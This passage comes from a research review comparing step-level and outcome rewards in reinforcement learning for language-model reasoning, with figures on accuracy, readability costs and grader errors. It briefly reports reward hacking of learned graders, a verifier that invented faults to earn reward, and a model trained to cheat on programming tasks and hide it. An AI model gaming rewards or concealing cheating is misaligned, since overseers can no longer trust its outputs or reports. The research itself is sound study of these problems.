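| Qwen2.5-7B | ProverQA, extra-hard | Formal prover | 87.0 | 91.9 | Correct and sound: 11.9% → 56.1% |

In the first row, the researchers replaced the outcome reward with the step reward. In the other rows, they kept the outcome reward and added the step checks to it.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

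Step rewards help a small model partly because it fails often. Palandye and colleagues sampled five answers per problem. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all five answers will be wrong 59% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from an outcome reward. A step reward can still favour the answer that got furthest. Even the "process-only" reward gave credit for reaching the final answer, because the last calculation in the reference solution normally gives that answer.

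When the reward combined step and outcome supervision, accuracy was 61.1% with 90% of the weight on steps, 57.4% with 50%, and 49.3% with 10%. The last figure is 4.5 points below the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. They report one result per setting, so the drop could also reflect ordinary variation between runs.

Xie and colleagues first measured how often an outcome reward credits the wrong steps. In 1,000 solutions by the 8-billion-parameter model, a judge found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct final answer, and that 49.9% of the steps were right in solutions with a wrong final answer.

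GPT-5 wrote a short checklist for grading the steps of each training problem, after solving the problem several times and comparing its correct and failed attempts. One problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The checklist credits a solution for multiplying the equations to get 12, expanding the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtracting 2 to get 10. It also lists a pitfall, forgetting the 2. A smaller model matches each checklist item to a step in the solution. The three credits split 0.8 equally, so a correct multiplication adds about 0.27 to its step's score, and forgetting the 2 subtracts 1 from the later step's score. The training program normalizes these scores against the same-numbered step in the other sampled answers and adds them to the usual advantage for a correct answer.

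Some of the improvement might come from GPT-5's knowledge of the solutions. A third run helps to roughly separate this effect from that of scoring individual steps. It used the same checklists and judge but combined the results into one score for the whole response. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 69.0% in this run, 1.7 points more than with the outcome reward. Assigning the scores to individual steps added another 3.6 points. For the larger model, the two increases were 0.8 and 2.8 points.

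Scores on individual benchmarks are less stable than these averages. The larger model's biggest gain over the outcome reward, 8.5 points, came on Minerva Math. The smaller model's score on that benchmark ranged from 58.5% to 66.5% when Xie and colleagues changed only the judge used in training.

### What happened to the reasoning

Chen and colleagues found by far the largest change in the quality of reasoning. Their model writes each step both in ordinary language and as a structured record of the premises, rule and conclusion. A response receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and a prover verifies every step, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, and 0.1 if only the format is correct. The reward covers the whole response, so it doesn't identify which step failed.

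Training on outcomes alone raised accuracy on the hard problems from 46.0% to 91.3%, and the share of responses that were both correct and sound from 9.0% to 22.0%. The share of correct answers that were sound therefore rose only from about 20% to 24%, whereas it reached 82% with the step checks.

These figures probably overstate the difference somewhat. A language model judged soundness, and the two versions wrote in different formats, so the structured steps may have been rated sound more often partly because of their format. The accuracy gains are also small in absolute terms, since 5 points on the extra-hard set is about six of its 128 problems.

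An outcome reward isn't indifferent to reasoning, however. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, GRPO favours correct chains on average. Let p be the share of sampled chains that are correct, α the chance that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an incorrect chain. The expected advantage of a correct chain approaches

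(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.05, this comes to about 1.64. If β is 0.5, it falls to about 0.65.

The size of β may explain much of Chen and colleagues' result. They kept only problems with the answer "true" or "false", so a chain with a broken argument could still reach the right answer about half the time. They also ran the comparison on puzzles about islanders who either lie or tell the truth. With eight islanders, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. About half of the outcome-trained model's correct answers had sound reasoning. Step checks raised accuracy on these puzzles from 94.3% to 97.4%, and the share of responses with both a correct answer and sound reasoning from 47.9% to 80.9%.

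Experiments outside mathematics also suggest that outcome rewards do little to improve reasoning. In *FaithRL* (2026), step-level rewards raised the share of steps supported by the evidence from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO hardly changed it. *GRACE* (2026) tested models that reason from supplied documents. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the task reward alone improved its answers but lowered its faithfulness to the documents from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a step reward improved both the answers and their faithfulness.

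Palandye and colleagues' model is the exception. They report in their abstract that step rewards improved reasoning, but their detailed results show the opposite. On 45 test questions, the step-rewarded model produced 10 valid chains, compared with 18 for the outcome-rewarded model and 27 for the model trained on a mixture of both rewards with 90% of the weight on steps. The step-rewarded model's chains were long, sometimes repeated steps and often contradicted themselves. Rewarding a model for matching individual calculations evidently doesn't ensure that they form a valid argument, though 45 questions are too few to establish the size of the effect.

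### Why DeepSeek avoided learned graders

Despite these results, DeepSeek did not use step rewards for R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* cites the risk of reward hacking, as well as the substantial computing power and added complexity involved in retraining a neural reward model. Such a grader needs retraining because the model it grades begins to write solutions unlike those the grader learned from.

DeepSeek applied these objections to learned graders of both final outcomes and steps. None of the objections concerns readability, since a model can exploit a grader in clear English. DeepSeek separately hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning limit exploration, and only this hypothesis predicts that readable steps would lower accuracy.

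DeepSeek had good reason to worry about reward hacking. In R1's final stage, it used learned preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use led to hacking. Xie and colleagues saw something similar when they gave one checklist score to a whole response. The average number of self-correcting phrases per response rose from 0.9 to 25.4, and many responses became repetitive. Assigning the scores to individual steps reduced the average to 14.8, still far above 0.9. They give no figure for the outcome-only run, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general.

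Researchers have found ways to limit the problem. Xie and colleagues normalize the outcome and step rewards separately, so that noise in the checklist scores does not distort comparisons between right and wrong answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses step scores only to filter out training examples in which a right answer comes with poor reasoning or a wrong answer with good reasoning. Chen and colleagues use a formal prover, which is not a neural network and needs no retraining, but a model could still leave part of its argument out of the records that the prover checks.

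### Proofs graded for rigor

DeepSeek did later train a model against a learned grader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs. Outcome rewards are of little use for this because a proof often has no final number to check, and models trained on final answers still frequently wrote invalid proofs and then judged them correct.

Mathematicians first graded sample proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. A verifier learned to predict these grades and list each proof's faults. It could earn full reward by predicting the right grade while inventing faults, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults were real. This raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its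 grades less accurate.

The proof writer then trained against the verifier. It has to produce a proof and an assessment of that proof, and if the format is correct its reward is

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5. If the model gives it that score and describes the faults accurately, it earns 0.38 for the proof and 0.24 for the self-assessment, a total of 0.62. If it rates the proof as perfect, the self-assessment earns at most half its share, and the total is at most 0.50. The model therefore earns more by finding faults, and more still by repairing them before it finishes.

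As the proof writer improved, Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on new proofs that were hard to grade. DeepSeek had wanted to avoid this kind of retraining with R1. To reduce the work involved, they had the verifier examine each proof many times and accepted a fault only when a majority of further checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

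The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with extensive searching and checking at test time. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results show that a model trained to write rigorously and checkably can still be very strong at mathematics.

This result can't give a legibility tax, because there is no matching model trained on outcomes alone. The task also requires checkable writing, because a proof that omits necessary details loses marks however good the underlying idea is, so a model can't gain by being obscure. The verifier grades the finished proof as a whole rather than rewarding each step separately, and it puts no direct pressure on any rough work the model does beforehand. In this respect, the training is more like a prover–verifier game than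 step supervision of a chain of thought.

### Familiar problems and familiar methods

The training comparisons show that step rewards need not reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues gained at least 1.7 points on their logic problems, and Palandye and colleagues gained 10 by switching from outcome to step rewards. The exceptions are the mixture with 10% of the weight on steps, losses of half a point or less on some of the easier islander puzzles, and Uesato and colleagues' comparison with the outcome reward model. Xie's and Chen's groups were testing their own methods and probably tuned them more than the outcome-only runs.

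The findings are less consistent on how to deliver the feedback. *FaithMed* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, found that rewarding individual steps improved accuracy more reliably than giving the whole response one process score. Chen and colleagues succeeded with a single reward for the whole response, perhaps because a formal prover makes far fewer mistakes than a learned grader.

None of the three main comparisons from 2026 measured whether people could follow the models' reasoning. The outcome-trained models' reasoning may never have become hard to read, in which case step rewards had little useful but unreadable reasoning to suppress. The differences in accuracy also combine the effects of readability and better feedback, so they don't show how much readability alone changes accuracy.

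None of the comparisons used problems whose best solutions lie outside familiar human methods. GSM8K needs only school arithmetic, the competition problems have published answers, and a program generated the logic problems from standard rules of inference. A model loses little accuracy on such problems by following conventional methods.

Several of the step rewards would also have discouraged unconventional solutions. In the cafeteria apple problem, the reference steps are 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. A model that adds the delivery first writes 23 + 6 = 29 and 29 − 20 = 9, which is equally valid. Under Palandye and colleagues' rule, only the second step matches, so the model earns half the reward. In Xie and colleagues' algebra problem, a model that solved for x and y separately would get the right answer but none of the three credits for the standard steps. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that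 their checklists may neglect valid strategies that GPT-5 rarely uses.

A formal prover is less likely to reject new methods because it accepts any step that follows from its premises, whether or not a person would have thought of it. Chen and colleagues limited each step to fewer than five premises, which keeps steps small without favouring a particular route. But they tested this approach only on short deductions, where an unfamiliar method would have helped little.

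## What the readability costs imply for step supervision

Most attempts to make reasoning readable have lowered accuracy, while step supervision has raised it in most direct comparisons. Both can be true, because readability is only one of the things that change when a grader starts to score steps. One way to write the net effect on accuracy is

net effect = F − R − U − E

F is the accuracy gained from more frequent feedback. R is the accuracy lost by keeping the steps in a form the grader can read. U is the accuracy lost when the grader marks valid but unfamiliar methods wrong, and E is the accuracy lost to ordinary grading errors. All four are in percentage points, relative to the same model trained on final answers alone. Treating them as separate is a simplification, since the grader is also more likely to misgrade a muddled step.

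The readability studies measure only R, and only roughly. The direct comparisons measure the net effect, which already includes R, so subtracting a readability cost from their results would count the same loss twice. An estimate of R is still useful because it indicates how much of the benefit might disappear in a model that would otherwise have drifted into reasoning its grader can't follow.

### Feedback that may not help and graders that make mistakes

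F can be close to zero. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes an extensive search for a useful step reward on deductive problems. The researchers tried several ways to divide the text into steps and to combine step scores with the outcome reward. The scores came from a language-model judge, rules that matched intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. No design worked for any of the three model sizes on either dataset. Published methods that raise accuracy are therefore probably a favourable sample of what people have tried.

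Graders can score correct steps too low and wrong steps too high. In examples from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a grader trained on sampled continuations gave a low score to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 into 23 and a high score to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), such graders often score plausible but wrong steps highly. This is partly because they learn from far more correct steps than wrong ones, since even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first decisive error.

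Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct steps and 5% of wrong ones. Correct steps score 0.90 higher on average than wrong ones. If the grader accepts 45% of wrong steps, the difference shrinks to 0.50, and the feedback is little more than half as strong. Wrongful rejections matter more in long chains. A grader that rejects 2% of valid steps, independently of one another, passes every step of a valid 50-step solution only 36% of the time. Any reward that requires every step to pass would then withhold credit from most valid 50-step solutions.

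### The losses on one scale

The table gives the main readability results in points and as a share of the gain from unconstrained training. All scores are percentages.

| Comparison | Start | Unconstrained | Constrained | Points lost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero and Dev2, AIME | 15.6 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 / 62.3 = 6% |
| R1-Zero and Dev1, AIME | 15.6 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 / 62.3 = 30% |
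| Ukrainian GSM8K, language reward | 53.8 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 8.4 | 8.4 / 17.1 = 49% |
| Ukrainian GSM8K, narrower sampling (top-p 0.8) | 53.8 | 70.9 | 64.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 / 17.1 = 39% |
| Ukrainian MATH500, narrower sampling (top-p 0.8) | 35.6 | 47.6 | 35.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 / 12.0 = 98% |
| BigMath, information reward | about 7 | 23.6 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 / 16.6 = 28% |
| Kim and Lee, ordinary game | 9.6 | 57.0 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 34.7 / 47.4 = 73% |
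| Kim and Lee, translator | 9.6 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 47.4 = 0.2% |

The loss of about 20 points that Kirchner and colleagues report is left out here because they give the starting accuracy only in a chart. However, OpenAI says the prover improved half as much as it did with ordinary training, which puts the share near 50%.

These figures compare pairs of finished models. Other differences in training affect every comparison except the translator's, so the figures are not causal estimates of how much readability reduces accuracy.

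In one run in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, adding Korean problems to the Ukrainian ones lowered the model's Ukrainian MATH500 score by 5.6 points, or 47% of the gain by the same formula, although the model still reasoned in English. A loss this large can therefore have nothing to do with readability, and the 98% in the table probably includes some loss of this kind.

The measured cost also depends on the benchmark. Dev2 is 3.9 points behind R1-Zero on AIME, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists both at 95.9% on the easier MATH-500, where there is little room for a gap. Dobler and colleagues' gap of 1.3 to 4.1 points between English and native-language reasoning is hard to compare with the gains from training, because they average the gap over all their benchmarks but report the gains separately for different groups of tasks. Under the English reward, training in the tested language added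 about 28 points on average for the kinds of puzzle used in training and about 9 points for other kinds. A gap of 4.1 points is 15% of the first gain and 45% of the second.

### Why the losses differ so much

Constraints imposed on a finished model tend to lower accuracy more than constraints it has trained under. Li and colleagues' mask lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and Qi and colleagues' forced openings often lowered it by more than 10, while the gap after Dobler and colleagues' sustained training was much smaller. The models and tests differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

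How well a model knows the required language seems to matter at least as much as timing, since training didn't restore accuracy in the Ukrainian runs. A developer whose graders read English can largely ignore the Ukrainian rows of the table.

Losses also depend on what the reader must be able to do with the text. Requirements range from modest, such as keeping to one language, to severe, such as convincing a verifier trained against deliberate deception. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested a requirement between these two in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They removed the final answer from a chain of thought and asked a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the original question in view and once from the chain alone. The chain scored 1 for "sufficiency" if the two answers agreed and 0 otherwise.

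When Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on final answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 puzzle tasks. They then added the sufficiency score to the outcome reward with equal weight. Sufficiency rose, and accuracy was about the same as with outcome-only training. To check that the model wasn't simply copying the question into its reasoning chain, they removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the improvement remained.

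This is the best evidence that a model can write for a reader with little or no loss of accuracy, but the requirement is lenient. A chain that points clearly to a wrong answer can score 1, and so can one that skips steps. The model may also have had little accuracy to lose by changing its uninformative chains. On tasks where outcome-only training left the chains uninformative, a version trained to answer immediately did 5 points better on average, but it did 18 points worse where the chains were informative.

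Private scratch work may explain the largest difference in the table, between 34.7 points for the ordinary game and 0.1 for the translator. But when scratch work is allowed, the grader supervises only the write-up, so the translator's result is weak evidence about step supervision.

| Constraint | When it applies | Strength in the language | What a reader must be able to do | Private scratch work | Points lost |
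|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's language reward, 7B model | During training | Strong | Recognize the language | No | No clear loss in mathematics, slight loss in coding |
| Language reward in Ukrainian | During training | Weak | Recognize the language | No | 8.4 |
| English masked in QwQ | After training | Strong | Recognize the language | No | 5.6 |
| Yu and colleagues' sufficiency reward | During training | Strong | Reach the same answer from the chain alone | No | No clear loss |
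| Kirchner and colleagues' game | During training | Strong | Tell right from wrong despite an adversary | No | About 20 |
| Kim and Lee's translator | During training | Strong | Tell right from wrong despite an adversary | Yes | 0.1 |
| Step supervision in English | During training | Strong | Judge each step | No | Not measured separately |

### A range for the cost of readable steps

Step supervision most resembles a constraint that applies throughout training, in a language the model handles well, where a grader must follow and judge every step and the model has no private scratch work. That places it between the sufficiency reward and Kirchner and colleagues' game in the table. It demands more than the sufficiency reward because the grader has to find errors inside the chain, but less than the game because the model does not also learn to deceive the grader, and a correct solution does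 not lose its reward just because others are more convincing.

An estimate that readable steps lose between 0 and 30% of the accuracy gain from training seems defensible. The lower end comes from the sufficiency reward and the language results in English and Chinese, which put the loss at about zero. The upper end comes partly from Kirchner and colleagues' prover, which lost half of its gain. If the deceptive role and the unusual reward caused half of that loss, readability accounts for the rest, about 25% of the gain. The BigMath result is close to this, at 28%, though it comes from a different kind of constraint. If training on final answers adds 20 points, requiring readable steps would reduce that gain by 0 to 6 points.

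The lower half of the range looks more likely, because both results behind the upper end include losses that have nothing to do with readability. The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The constraint is present from the start of reinforcement learning.
- The grader reads the model's strongest language.
- The problems resemble the school and competition mathematics in these studies.
- The model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer.
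- About half of Kirchner and colleagues' loss came from the adversarial design. Nobody has measured this proportion, and if it were zero the upper end would be 50%.

For comparison, the step rewards of Xie's and Chen's groups produced net gains of 1.7 to 5.2 points in their main tests. Palandye and colleagues' model scored 33.1% before training, so replacing the outcome reward with the step reward increased its gain from training by almost half. They measured the starting model without a chain of thought, which probably makes the gains from both rewards look larger than they were.

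Suppose outcome training raises accuracy by 20 points, and step supervision adds 7 more through better feedback but loses 1 to grading errors. If keeping the reasoning readable lowers accuracy by 3 points, step supervision is still 3 points ahead of outcome training. If it lowers accuracy by 6, the two are tied. Within this range, readability can determine whether step supervision improves accuracy, but it would rarely cause a large loss alone.

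### Methods that the grader does not know

The range leaves out U, which could be larger than everything else. A solution can be in plain English, with every step written out, and still fail because the grader doesn't recognize the approach.

Suppose a model can use either of two methods on a class of problems: a familiar one that reaches the right answer 70% of the time and an unfamiliar one that does so 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer plus 0.5 times the average step score. If the grader gives the familiar steps 0.9 and the unfamiliar ones 0.4, the average reward is 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15 for the familiar method and 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10 for the unfamiliar one. Training then favours the familiar method, leaving the model 20 percentage points less accurate on these problems than it could be. If the grader gave the unfamiliar steps 0.6, that method's average reward would be 1.20,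 and training would favour it instead. In general, training favours the less accurate method when its advantage in step score, multiplied by the weight on steps, exceeds the other method's advantage in accuracy.

The drop in an overall score depends on how common such problems are. U is 2 points if they make up a tenth of a benchmark and 10 points if they make up half, which is more than the whole readability range for a 20-point gain. None of the studies here measures this, because their problems have good conventional solutions.

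Research on automatic graders shows that the mechanism is real. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a language model's grades for student proofs with those of graduate and undergraduate assistants. The model sometimes compared a proof with the instructor's solution and marked it down if the approach differed significantly. It also penalized students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. On one late subproblem, the two groups of assistants agreed on 93.3% of the solutions, while the model agreed with either group on only 33.3%.

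*RefGrader* (2025), a study of competition proofs, reports that a grader struggles to give fair partial credit when it can't solve the problem by the approach a proof uses, even if it can solve it another way. This is a serious weakness for step supervision, which depends on judging partial progress. Supplying several reference solutions improved the grading considerably, but someone has to know the alternative methods already.

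Dropping the reference solution can cause a grader to miss serious errors. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a flawed proof of a Putnam competition problem. A grader with reference material found the critical error and gave the proof 1 point out of 7. Without that material, the grader called the proof essentially correct and gave it all 7. So a reference can lower E by reducing ordinary errors, but raise U by making the grader less willing to accept other methods.

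DeepSeek may have introduced this bias into R1's own training data. For some of the 600,000 reasoning examples, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each response with a reference. An example prompt in *DeepSeek-R1* defines a correct response as one that matches the reference in both its reasoning process and its conclusion. If V3 applied that definition literally, it discarded responses that reached the right answer through different reasoning.

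It is harder to say whether models trained on outcomes find methods that graders wouldn't recognize. DeepSeek argues that human-written solutions can hold a model back because they lack explicit reflection and verification, but a person can easily follow both. The case for a large U therefore depends on what stronger models might discover on harder problems.

The closest evidence on originality comes from outside mathematics. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. Adding a process reward raised originality by 5.3 points and lowered predicted citation impact by 3.7. The same reward sharply reduced both measures in ReAct, a standard design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The paper attributes the difference to whether the model has distinct moves available for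 being more or less creative. This is weak evidence about mathematics because research proposals don't have right answers, but it suggests that process rewards needn't make a model more conventional.

### Reasons to expect a smaller cost

The estimate of U assumes that an outcome reward would have left the model free to explore. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) casts doubt on this. The researchers first taught a model to solve puzzles by imitation, then trained it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method similar to GRPO. On hard olympiad problems, the model went from proposing 2.0 hypotheses per solution to 0.6, and from backtracking 0.41 times to 0.08. On the training puzzles, both rates fell by at least 95% while the solve rate rose. A novelty bonus brought both back towards their earlier levels on the olympiad problems. An outcome reward would evidently remove some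 of the variety that a step grader might suppress anyway.

Making reasoning clearer can also help a model learn. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which outcome training had produced uninformative chains. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain solutions as if to a student, and fine-tuned their small model on up to 512 of these explanations, without the final answers. After reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model reached roughly 50% to 63% accuracy with the larger sets of explanations, compared with about 30% without any. The explanations also taught the model how to do the tasks, so readability doesn't explain the whole gain.

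*TRACE* (2026) is cleaner in that respect because it changes only the reward. The added reward scores an argument's structure, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of what an argument contains. Combining this score with rewards for accuracy and length raised accuracy from 77.9% to 84.7% on one test and from 57.9% to 59.9% on another, with chains of the same length, so the cost on the scale used above is negative.

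Anwar and colleagues saw a change in the same direction in a model deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. Training for more informative chains, with a limit on how far the model's outputs could change, raised the share of genuinely correct programs from 11.2% to 48.6%. Much of that gain came from cheating less, so it is weak evidence about an honest model.

The remaining possibility is to make the grader more tolerant of false starts. Reasoning models often try an approach, abandon it and start again. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that an automatic grader gave near-zero scores to proofs that began with a false start, even when the final proof was completely correct, while human graders judged only the final argument. Using such a grader as a training reward would discourage the exploration that helps models solve hard problems.

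*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) describes a reward that avoids much of this. In a wrong solution, it penalizes only the thoughts directly responsible for the wrong answer, not the ideas the model abandoned. In a correct solution, the step reward is proportional to the model's success rate on that problem. A model that solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts gets step rewards a fifth as large as those for a model that always solves it. The grader's preferences therefore have the least influence on the hardest problems, where an unusual approach is most likely to be useful.

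A formal solver can be even more tolerant. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), a solver checks the steps of logic puzzles. The reward weights the right answer at 0.60, new valid deductions at 0.40 and consistency with the solution at 0.30, and subtracts up to 0.15 for contradictions. None of these terms favours the route a person would take. But the model must write each step in a form that the solver can parse, so this kind of grader reduces U by requiring a stricter kind of readability.
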